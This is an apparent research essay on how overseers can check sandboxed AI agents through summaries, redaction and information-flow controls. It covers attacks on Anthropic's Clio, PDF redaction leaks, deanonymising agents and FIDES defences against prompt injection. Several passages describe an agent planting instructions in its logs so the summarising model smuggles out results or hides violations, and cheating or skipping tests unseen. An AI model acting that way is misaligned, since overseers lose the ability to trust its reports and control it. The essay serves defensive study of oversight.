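Human review is a weaker defence than it sounds. Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack that produces harmless-looking descriptions. With Claude models, the share of descriptions containing the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the attack succeeded almost as often as before. They didn't show the descriptions to human reviewers, so nobody knows how many reviewers would have noticed something odd.

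Annamalai and colleagues also argue that Anthropic has made the attack more likely by opening the system to outside researchers and publishing the results. A researcher, or a friend of one, may know the question and the timing in advance. They add that malicious actors reportedly already submit very large numbers of conversations to Claude. Anthropic's analysis separately covers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study. If one person did both, Anthropic's practice of running every study on WildChat first wouldn't reveal the problem, because the planted conversations would appear only in the real data. Anthropic's argument is convincing when the attacker is a stranger with a single target, but less so when the attacker is a dishonest researcher who would accept any of several thousand targets.

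Anthropic had also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the published descriptions. The team had two weeks, a list of harms to look for and $1,000 of Claude credit, and could not re-identify anyone. This is useful evidence about readers who have only the published text, but it doesn't settle the dispute about planted conversations, because an attacker has to plant them before the study runs. Annamalai and colleagues think audits are most informative when auditors assume a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

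The three researchers who attacked Clio doubt that better filters will be enough, and they want formal guarantees. They also ran the attack on Urania, the differentially private alternative. Depending on the models, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15 to 51 per cent of the time at an epsilon of 25, and 58 to 100 per cent at an epsilon of 50. In theory, an epsilon of 25 guarantees almost no privacy, so the noise evidently protects people better in practice than the formal guarantee implies. One of the three works at Google Research, and Google built Urania, but the attack on Clio doesn't depend on which alternative is better.

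Before Anthropic announced its work with outside researchers, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, took a middle position in *Research highlight*. He thought Clio might not need differential privacy as long as Anthropic kept the outputs to itself and handled them carefully. He objected that Anthropic's privacy analysis presented the design as safe in itself instead of relying on those conditions. Anthropic has since published a threat model, which answers part of his objection, but it has also published the outputs, so his first condition no longer holds.

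The obstacles that protect Claude's users mostly disappear in a sandbox, because the agent writes all the logs that the summarising model reads and doesn't need thousands of accounts or luck in the sampling. An agent that also knows what the overseer will ask could put instructions to the summarising model in its logs, either to smuggle out a result or to hide a violation. An operator who doesn't trust the agent therefore has to assume that it can influence the summary.

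### Three outside studies

This dispute arose from the closest real case of outsiders studying an AI system through summaries alone. In spring 2026, three groups ran their own studies with Anthropic Insights. A Stanford lab studied how people collaborate with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

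| Who | What they saw |
|---|---|
| Claude | The sampled conversations |
| Anthropic's research team | Every cluster description and count, before release |
| Stanford, Oxford and METR | The descriptions and counts that passed review, with a brief reason for each change or removal |
| The public | Exactly what the three groups received |

Anthropic's researchers didn't read the conversations either. The contracts allowed the company to object only over user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, or information that could help people break its usage rules. Otherwise, the groups could publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed Anthropic.

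### Reviewing summaries for hazards

Clio's automatic stages protect people's identities but do not filter out hazardous content, and if anything they make it more visible. Anthropic instructs the model that writes the descriptions to describe socially harmful topics without hesitation, because monitoring requires specific details. In the auditor's instructions, a sample description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts receives the top score of 5 because it identifies nobody.

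These choices are sensible for a company that wants to find misuse, but they would produce the wrong result for the invented device. The summary "Designs with a ceramic coating passed the final test" would also score a 5. Comparing each cluster with its neighbours makes such a summary more likely, because a model instructed to distinguish the successful runs from the failures will search for the fact that the sandbox should keep in.

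People therefore did the hazard review in the three studies. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before release. For misuse, they released descriptions of what users had attempted, such as getting guidance on a prohibited activity, accepting some of what Bostrom calls idea hazards to keep the public informed. They withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, since those details would let a reader do the same.

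Anthropic published how much its staff altered or removed in each study. The figures cover every reason for doing so, including privacy.

| Study | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size. A minimum count does not block such large clusters, and a trick for evading safeguards may well appear in one, because effective tricks spread.

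The rule makes oversight harder. Some of the withheld descriptions concerned failures of Anthropic's own safeguards, which an outside overseer would particularly want to examine, and Anthropic made the final decision about what to share. The researchers can see from the published percentages and brief reasons how much is missing, but not whether the company judged each case correctly. The reasons can also reveal information themselves, since readers who are told that a description contained a way around the safeguards learn that one exists.

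Imperial's team found one pattern that matters more for hazardous content than for privacy. When many unrelated people use the same software tool, their cluster's description can pick up phrases peculiar to that tool. The team used such phrases to link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, because the link doesn't lead to an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Nor does it count it as a violation if readers can recover a withheld count by subtraction, unless that exposes someone.

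Anthropic considers a much higher minimum number of users per cluster the most effective remedy, because only extremely popular tools could then appear. This helps with privacy, but it would not hide a protected fact such as the use of a restricted material, which would pass any minimum if every run used it. Anthropic also plans to change how the model writes descriptions so that they keep less of the original's distinctive wording. That change would help a sandbox operator more, though a restricted material can be recognisable even in plain words.

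### Errors that nobody can check

A summary that leaks nothing can still mislead the overseer. Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement of each conversation, and a badly worded question can lead Claude to put conversations in misleading categories. The company admits such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

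They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. But WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than conversations with Claude, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made the descriptions misleading.

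Anthropic's guidance for the groups explains how this happens. Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even one that contains nothing relevant. In one hypothetical example, the question is how the user feels about running, and Claude concludes that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it because they seem to prefer sitting down. Likewise, an overseer who asks what an agent did wrong in each run will get a fault for every run. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

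Descriptions also tend toward the worst interpretation. Ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic attributes this partly to its own instructions to be specific about harm and partly to Claude's tendency to find a problem when asked for one. A cluster's name can therefore sound more serious than most of the conversations in it.

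Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but important events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditing, and a few authorised employees can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio showed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, and staff concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation only after investigating them. An overseer who saw only summaries would have suspected this but had no way to confirm it.

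The published accuracy figures offer limited reassurance. Tamkin and colleagues had Clio sort nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94 per cent of them in the right category. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84 per cent right. These tests measured whether Clio could identify a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns that the work did not validate Clio for questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, which are much closer to what an overseer would ask. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the study that came out of Stanford's work, reports that people led the collaboration in 72 per cent of conversations and tried to recover in 78.7 per cent of those that ran into friction. Both figures describe behaviour, and the precision of the second shouldn't be taken too literally.

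Fixed categories make some of this easier, as they do in Razeghi's semantic plans. Anthropic Insights produces different clusters each time it runs on the same data, so Anthropic advises researchers to measure frequency with categories chosen in advance and to use the open-ended descriptions for examples. Fixed categories also leak less information. Annamalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's system for analysing ChatGPT conversations uses predefined labels, so an attacker is unlikely to be able to extract arbitrary text, although rare combinations of labels might still identify someone.

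METR partly checked Claude's judgements by having it estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, then comparing the estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. A sandbox operator could similarly run the summarising model on invented logs with known faults and tell the overseer how many of the faults the summaries mentioned. The invented logs would have to closely resemble the real ones, or the overseer would be in the same position as the researchers who tested their questions on WildChat.

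## Redacted text and withheld reasoning

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's summaries can ask for the agent's own log with the sensitive words blacked out. The remaining text is exactly what the agent wrote. But the surrounding words limit what the blacked-out words could be, sometimes to only one possibility.

Suppose a line of the log reads, "An █████ plate measuring 10 by 10 by 1 centimetres weighed 270 grams." The missing word comes before "plate", so it is probably a material. It follows "an", so it starts with a vowel sound, which rules out steel, copper and granite. If the black bar is as wide as the original word, a reader can also discard materials with much shorter or longer names. Finally, the weight divided by the volume is 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, the density of aluminium, so the checker removed almost no information by deleting the word.

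### Names that fit the gap

Most fonts give letters different widths, so a bar that exactly covers a name shows how wide the name was. A reader with a list of possible names can rule out those that don't fit. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) found that many PDF files leak more than the width. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it makes tiny corrections to the positions of letters along each line that depend partly on the letters before them. If somebody blacks out a name after saving the file, the corrections to the visible letters still depend on the hidden ones.

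Bland and colleagues simulated redactions in newspaper text and counted how often a reader who guessed the most common name that fitted the gap would be right. The table compares their results for 10-point Calibri, in files from Word 2007 to 2016, with those for a monospaced font, in which all letters have the same width, so the gap shows only how many letters were removed.

| Hidden text | Reader's initial uncertainty | Leaked by monospaced font | Leaked by Calibri | Correct guesses with Calibri |
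|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5.9 bits | 3.0 bits | 5.8 bits | 98% |
| Surname | 13.1 bits | 2.7 bits | 12.2 bits | 81% |
| First name and surname | 19.6 bits | 3.1 bits | 15.9 bits | 38% |

The attack only works if the right name is on the reader's list. Anyone can list the world's countries, and listing the employees of a known company isn't much harder.

Bland and colleagues also tested 11 popular redaction tools. Two left the original words under the black box, where anyone could copy them, and the others preserved at least the approximate width of the hidden text. The team found more than 6,000 redactions in public documents, including US court filings, with the text still underneath, and more than 300 others where the positions of the remaining letters leaked information about the hidden text.

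A sandbox operator can prevent this leak by replacing every deleted passage with the same short marker before laying out the page, but the clues in the wording will remain.

### Words that the filter misses

Operators also increasingly use language models to find the words that need deleting. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names into two-sentence texts and asked 12 language models to pick out the personal information. Detection rates were 20 to 40 per cent lower than for common first names, and even the strongest models missed up to a fifth of the ambiguous names. For example, models took the surname Adomite for a substance in a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite" at a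 work site.

Newer models generally missed fewer names, but Pham and colleagues also found a problem that better vocabulary won't solve. Users often give a chatbot instructions, such as to leave a certain word unchanged, and the model meant to remove private details may follow them too. In tests on Clio, the summarising system, such text made the unusual names up to four times as likely to be missed.

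These tests covered people's names, so the figures don't apply directly to hazardous content. Filters would probably have similar difficulty there, because code names and trade names for materials often resemble ordinary words. Agents' logs also contain many instructions to tools and other agents, and a filter might treat any of these as instructions to itself.

### Interviews without names

Even a filter that finds every name can leave a person recognisable. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 scientists who mentioned a publication and had a language model with web search look for it. It found the specific work for six of them, and some of these works were theses, which have only one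 author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answers the question of consent, though Li doubts that participants understood how easily someone could find them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. The interviews don't come with the participants' names, so outsiders can't confirm any of these matches.

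Both teams therefore also tested their methods on people whose identities they knew. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the names, links and account handles. The agent identified 226 of them (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. The team acknowledges that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

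Wen and Li had a language model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people. The five best attackers identified the person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Some models could identify 15 to 28 per cent from their training alone, without web search. For six of the models, 89 to 97 per cent of high-confidence identifications were correct, so confidence was a useful guide to which answers to trust. The best attackers' success rate is far above the 3.4 per cent for the real interviews, partly because the people all had a public profile and the writing model had instructions to include as many of their details as would fit naturally. The invented interviews are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating the risk to an ordinary participant.

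That comparison used 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. Twelve versions of the attacker tried to identify them again after different kinds of editing.

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average success of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Standard software masks names, places and organisations | 0.4% | 62% |
| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 1.5% | 46% |
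| A model trained on records of earlier attacks chooses what to delete | 2.6% | 35% |
| False details replace the true ones | 0.9% | 34% |

After the standard masking, the best attacker still identified 85 per cent of the people. Wen and Li explain that the identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrasing, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time, which together may fit only one person even though each fits many. The false details didn't always help, because some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors.

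Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. Wen and Li suggest that this is because public indexes list professors' affiliations and publications, which together point to one person. An agent's technical log is much more like a professor's interview than an actor's. If the method it describes already appears in a paper, the unredacted steps may be enough to find that paper. A reader can't look up a new method and has to work out the missing part.

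### The energy of the first atomic bomb

The best-known example of working out a missing number comes from the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission declassified a report with 25 images of the fireball, each with a length scale and the exact time since detonation. The British physicist G. I. Taylor used these images to estimate the bomb's energy in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion. II*.

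The size of the fireball depends mainly on the energy E, the time t and the density of the surrounding air, ρ. Their units alone almost settle the formula. Energy is measured in kilograms times metres squared, divided by seconds squared. Only the density contains kilograms, so it has to appear once. The seconds require dividing by t², and getting the metres right then takes the fifth power of the radius R:

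E = K × ρ × R⁵ / t².

The units can't determine the plain number K. Taylor calculated it from the equations for the motion of the gas and got 0.856, on the assumption that hot air behaves in one respect like air at room temperature. One of the photographs shows a radius of 130 metres after 0.025 seconds. With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre,

E = 0.856 × 1.25 × 130⁵ / 0.025² ≈ 6.4 × 10¹³ joules,

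or about 15,000 tons of TNT. Somebody who knew only the argument from units and set K to 1 would have got about 17,500.

*Explosion analysis from images* (Díaz, 2020) points out that a single photograph can't show whether the formula applies. Taylor used the whole series, found that nearly all the points fell on the predicted line, and estimated 16,800 tons. *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (Mone and Seshadri, 2024) lists a modern estimate of 22,100 tons based on debris from the explosion. Taylor's figure leaves out energy that escaped from the fireball as radiation.

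Historians disagree about whether Taylor revealed a closely kept secret, as the popular story says. Deakin (2011), in *The First Atomic Test*, writes that the yield was still classified when Taylor published and that the US army mildly admonished him for it. *On the Symmetry of Blast Waves* (2021) also describes the yield as a secret. Díaz says that it was public knowledge by 1950, when the paper came out, and that Taylor was an insider who had advised the bomb project and been invited to the test. President Truman had announced in August 1945 that the Hiroshima bomb was more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT, so the rough scale of such weapons was public, whether or not the exact Trinity yield was.

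The example doesn't depend on Taylor, however. According to Deakin, the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov published a solution to the same problem in 1946, though he didn't estimate the bomb's yield. From July 1947, a reader with Sedov's paper and the photographs could have estimated the yield. A censor who looked only for the yield would have found nothing to remove from the photographs. Only a censor who knew the physics would have known to remove the scale or the times. Even blurring the scale would have helped, because the energy depends on the fifth power of the radius, so a 10 per cent error in the radius becomes an error of about 60 per cent in the energy.

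### Reasoning that users never see

Commercial reasoning models show summaries in place of their reasoning, which is redaction on a larger scale. Companies hide the reasoning partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested whether the answers and summaries are enough to reconstruct something equally useful.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the typical summary was 592 tokens long, and the hidden reasoning was about 4.2 times as long. Nobody outside the company could compare a reconstruction with the original, so Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning is visible. They scored the overlap in words from 0 to 100. Reconstructions from the question, answer and summary scored 52.8, and reconstructions without the summary scored 49.0. Most of the measured overlap was therefore available from the question and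 answer alone. (An "answer" here can include a short worked solution.)

Word overlap is a crude measure, because any two attempts at the same problem share a lot of vocabulary. A small model that was asked to write out the reasoning, with no special training, scored 35 to 38. A better test is whether other models learn anything from the reconstructions. On JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, a small model called Qwen initially answered 28.3 per cent correctly. Training on reconstructions of R1's reasoning raised its score to 29.7 per cent when they were made without summaries and 36.3 per cent when they were made with them. Training on R1's real reasoning raised it to 43.7 per cent. The summaries accounted for most of the improvement from reconstructions, although they had added less than four points of word overlap.

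The results for GPT-5.4 mini need more careful reading because the reconstruction method relies on a helper, an open model with visible reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried both a weak and a strong helper. Some of what Qwen learned may have come from the helper rather than from the hidden reasoning.

| What Qwen was trained on | MATH500 (mathematics) | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
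| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| The weak helper's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructions made with the weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| The strong helper's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructions made with the strong helper | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training on the reconstructions worked much better than training on the visible text. But the reconstructions made with the weak helper added only two or three points compared with no training. With the strong helper, Qwen did no better on JEEBench than if it had learned from the helper directly. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs were evidently still of some use to a competitor with the reasoning hidden, but these figures don't show that anyone recovered most of its ability.

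Zhang and colleagues argue that it makes no practical difference whether a reconstruction matches the hidden text. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained one model on the real reasoning and answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and another on the same answers with invented reasoning in a style closer to that model's own. The second model scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two coding tests. Each result comes from a single training run, and the first model's score on one test fell from 66 to 34 per cent during training before recovering to 65, so the smaller gap could easily be chance. Wang also has ties to a service that sells this kind of data. Still, if invented reasoning is even roughly as good for training as the real reasoning, hiding the original protects much less than it seems to.

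In a sandbox, a plausible reconstruction of the agent's withheld reasoning is less useful to the overseer than to a thief. A thief who wants to build the device needs only a route to the working design, which may differ from the agent's. The overseer wants to know what the agent actually did, including whether it cheated or skipped a test. The reconstruction can't show that, because it would look just as plausible if the agent had cheated.

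### Strings that nothing predicts

Redaction works well on a randomly generated access key because the surrounding text doesn't make one character more likely than another, no formula connects the key to anything else, and no public page lists it. If an operator replaces every copy with a marker of fixed length, reading the redacted text doesn't improve the reader's chance of guessing the key. The same is largely true of the email addresses and phone numbers that Mehta planted, because readers can seldom work them out from the rest of a conversation.

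Digits are a good choice for identifiers even in a badly redacted PDF. They all have the same width in most fonts, so according to Bland and colleagues the gap reveals little more than how many there were. A four-digit catalogue number could therefore stay hidden where the width of the gap would expose a surname. But if the log also gave the design's weight, a reader with a table of weights could work out the number.

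An operator can test for such clues before release by giving strong models the redacted log, web access and any background documents a reader might have, then asking them to fill in the gaps. If a model recovers the redacted information, the redaction has failed. If none does, that is weaker evidence that the redaction works, because models improve and, as Li notes about the unpublished projects in the interviews, the missing information may appear online later.

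Hazardous facts are rarely as arbitrary as an access key. A method works because of physical and chemical relationships, which also help a knowledgeable reader work out a missing step. The operator can make a design's identity arbitrary by giving each design a random label before the work starts and keeping the list matching labels to designs inside the sandbox. The overseer can then follow design K7Q through all fifty repetitions of the final test without learning what it is. This works only if the log also omits the design's weight, materials and place in the catalogue, and without those details the overseer can't judge whether the test suited the design.

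## Rules for releasing information on purpose

An operator who has hidden the weight and materials of design K7Q may later decide that the overseer needs one of them. Computer scientists use the term declassification for the deliberate release of some information derived from secrets under a stated rule. They have studied it mainly in ordinary programs, where an analyst can read every line, and have found that many rules that look reasonable release far more than their writers intended.

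### Noninterference rules out useful reports

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference in 1982. One part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can affect what is later visible to the other. For a program, the test compares two runs. In *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, by Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, both runs start with the same public data but possibly different secrets, and the public results must match.

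Suppose everything in the sandbox counts as secret. In one run the agent tests all 1,024 designs, and in another it skips half of them and invents the results. Noninterference requires the overseer to receive the same report both times. The same holds for every other pair of runs, so the report can never vary. Any report from which the overseer can learn something about the work therefore violates noninterference.

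The operator can get around this by treating less information as secret. If only the identity of the winning design is secret, the sentence "the agent tested every design and kept to the protocol" satisfies noninterference, as long as the agent would have written it whichever design had won. But an overseer who wants to check the agent's conclusion needs evidence that depends on the winner, and the operator has to make an exception to noninterference to release it.

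### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the many proposed kinds of exception by four questions: what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that answers only one of these can be easy to defeat. In their example, a shop may record at most four digits of a customer's card number. This rule limits what the shop records but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can pick them asks for different ones at each purchase and eventually gets the whole number.

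Banerjee and colleagues describe a rule that covers all four questions. A clinic's bookkeeper may send an insurer a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The bookkeeper and the insurer's representative must both have valid credentials. Only one marked line of the program may release the diagnosis. Before that line runs, a doctor must have committed to the diagnosis, the program must have found the latest version of the record, and an audit log must show who is sending what to whom.

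Sabelfeld and Sands considered a fifth question, why the release happens, but left it for the system's designers to answer before anyone writes code. A sandbox operator soon has to answer it too, because the case for telling an overseer which method worked depends on what the overseer will do with that information.

They also propose four principles for checking whether a definition of security handles exceptions sensibly.

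| Principle | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Rewriting code that makes no deliberate release, without changing what it does, doesn't affect the verdict | A program uses a secret to choose between "x + 1" and "1 + x", and fails although the two are always equal |
| Conservativity | A program with no deliberate releases passes exactly when it satisfies noninterference | "If the secret is greater than itself, publish 0" fails, although it never publishes anything |
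| Monotonicity of release | Marking more releases as deliberate can't make an acceptable program unacceptable | A program fails because it marks a publicly known constant as a deliberate release |
| Non-occlusion | A deliberate release can't hide another leak | A password checker announces its verdict, then publishes a different secret, and passes |

Failures of non-occlusion are the most dangerous for a sandbox. An exit check fails this way if it approves a report for containing the permitted count and ignores the comment below it. The principles are not absolute, and Sabelfeld and Sands treat a failure as a sign that somebody should look more closely.

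### An average that is really one result

Suppose the operator allows the agent to publish the average of three test results but no individual result. The following program publishes an average, as the rule requires:

```
result2 := result1
result3 := result1
report  := declassify((result1 + result2 + result3) / 3)
```

By the time the program calculates the average, all three results are copies of the first, so the average equals the first result. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers call this kind of trick a laundering attack because it uses a permitted release to get other secrets out.

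Their remedy, delimited release, adapts the comparison of two runs. The programmer marks the expressions that the program may release, in this case the average. The comparison then covers only pairs of runs in which the marked expressions have the same initial values. If the public results can still differ, the program has released something else and fails the check.

| Results at the start | Average at the start | Report from an honest program | Report from the laundering program |
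|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 50, 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Both sets of results average 50, so a reader who learned only the average could not tell them apart. The honest program publishes 50 for both sets and passes. The laundering program publishes 90 for one and 40 for the other, so it fails.

The test works because a marked expression refers to the secrets' values in the initial state, as Lux and Mantel (2009) explain. If it referred to the values at the moment of release, the overwritten results would have exactly the permitted average. Banerjee and colleagues use the values at the moment of release, so they have to forbid programs from overwriting a secret before releasing it. They admit that this is impractical for something like an electronic wallet, whose balance changes with every purchase, and suggest that rules refer to the values at the start of a session.

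An agent may change its data for a good reason, such as correcting a mislabelled test. The operator could have the test equipment save each result where the agent can't alter it, and define the permitted average over those saved results. A short ordinary program should then calculate the average, because nobody can yet analyse a language model line by line.

Delimited release guarantees only that a program reveals nothing beyond the marked expressions, which can reveal more than the operator realises. If every design in the catalogue has a different weight, permission to publish the winner's weight is also permission to publish its name, because the weight identifies the design. Sabelfeld and Sands point out the same problem with encryption. Under this definition, a program that may publish an encrypted secret may also publish the secret itself, because the definition doesn't account for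 how hard the encryption is to break. A program that is allowed to publish the average also satisfies the definition even if the average is itself the hazardous fact, such as the success rate of method A.

The definition also doesn't restrict where the release happens, so a program can publish a value without marking the release if a line elsewhere in the code deliberately releases the same value, even if that line never runs. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore limit both what a program releases and where, since either limit alone leaves room for laundering.

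### Keeping untrusted input out of the decision

The attacker collected the card number by influencing which digits the shop chose. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, which is meant to prevent this. A system satisfies it if an attacker who can watch the system and change some of its data or code never learns more about the secrets than one who can only watch.

If the agent can choose which designs an average covers, it could pick a single design, or a group whose average encodes the winner's catalogue number. A trusted program can remove that choice by fixing the group before the agent starts. The planted conversations that exposed patients in the copy of Clio exploited the same weakness, because text from outsiders influenced what the summaries revealed.

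Robustness does not limit what a system releases, so the operator also needs a rule about content. Sabelfeld and Sands note that every leak counts as intended under the definition unless an attacker can affect it, so a program that prints the winner's name every Friday is robust.

Robustness is also hard to apply if the operator distrusts the agent, because the agent writes most of what an overseer would want to read. Strict robustness would prevent any of it from affecting a release. A weaker version allows endorsement, in which the operator decides to trust some data after a check. For example, the exit program might accept a log entry only after verifying a digital signature from the test equipment. That works for measurements, but the agent's explanation of why it chose a test has no comparable signature.

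### Harmless items that become secret together

A release can be dangerous because of what was released earlier, and US rules on classified information take this into account. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and does not appear in any single item.

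In the running example, the winner's weight of 412 grams becomes dangerous to release once the operator has published a table of every design's weight. Delimited release doesn't prevent this, because rules that permit both items also permit everything that can be inferred from combining them.

The rule has to depend on what has already been released. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a secret encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once. Neither the encrypted text nor the pad reveals anything about the secret on its own, but anyone with both can decrypt it. A sensible rule lets the program release either one only if it hasn't released the other.

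Such a rule can break the monotonicity principle. If a program releases the pad and also contains a release marked "encrypted text" that reveals nothing, the rule forbids the program, even though it would allow the program without that harmless release. An operator with hazardous content could accept that false alarm. Keeping a complete record of what has come out is harder, because some of the other pieces may be in a journal or on a competitor's website, which the exit's log doesn't cover.

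### Labels for AI agents

AI agents choose their next step as they go, so nobody can check the whole program in advance. Some recent systems instead attach labels to the data and check each action just before the agent takes it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Microsoft called FIDES. It mainly defends against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in an email or web page.

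FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the agent derives from several sources may go only to people allowed to read all of them, and it counts as untrusted if any source was untrusted. For example, if Alice and Bob may read the test protocol but only Alice may read the results, then only Alice may read a summary of both.

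When the agent asks to use a tool, such as one that sends email, an ordinary program checks the labels. It can block the agent from sending data to anyone not on the list of readers. It can also block any action with serious consequences if untrusted data influenced the agent's decision. An operator who applies only the second check gets a form of robust declassification, in which the agent may send restricted data to anyone as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision.

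FIDES hides some data from the agent. If a tool returns an untrusted email, the agent sees only a placeholder. The agent can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have a separate language model read the email and answer a question about it. That model can't use tools, and the agent can restrict its reply to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. The reply keeps the email's labels, along with a note of how restricted its form is. A rule can then accept a yes-or-no reply where it would refuse free text, because one bit can carry very little of a hidden instruction or a stolen secret. Many such replies together can still reveal the whole secret.

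FIDES gives a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It stops the agent from copying restricted data into a message, but it doesn't hide which tools the agent uses. If the agent reads the restricted results and then orders more ceramic powder, anyone who sees the order can infer something about those results. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would forbid almost every visible action once the agent had read anything restricted. They also assume that the language model is trustworthy, which an operator worried about the agent itself can't do.

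FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. Adding the label checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
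|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES did badly on travel because GPT-4o had trouble with the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model of the time, its travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

These results are little evidence of how well secrets would be protected. The experiments used placeholders only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and left out the restricted reply forms, which most of the tasks didn't need. The attacks are also dated. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) didn't use AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its attacks without any defence.

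### When labels spread

FIDES attaches the combined labels of everything a language model has read to everything it writes, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output. As the agent reads more, the list of permitted readers of its output can shrink but never grow. An agent that has opened one restricted log may then be unable to send the overseer even harmless information, such as the laboratory's opening hours. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading cannot remove such a block.

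One response is to ask a person for exceptions, but to try to ask less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that is told about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. If a harmless but untrusted email contains ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human decisions across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES's 76 per cent.

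Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data in the same way. They argue that the decision to release private information depends so much on the situation that a person should approve each particular message. The argument is stronger in a sandbox, where a general permission to share "the test log" would cover every sentence the agent might later draw from it.

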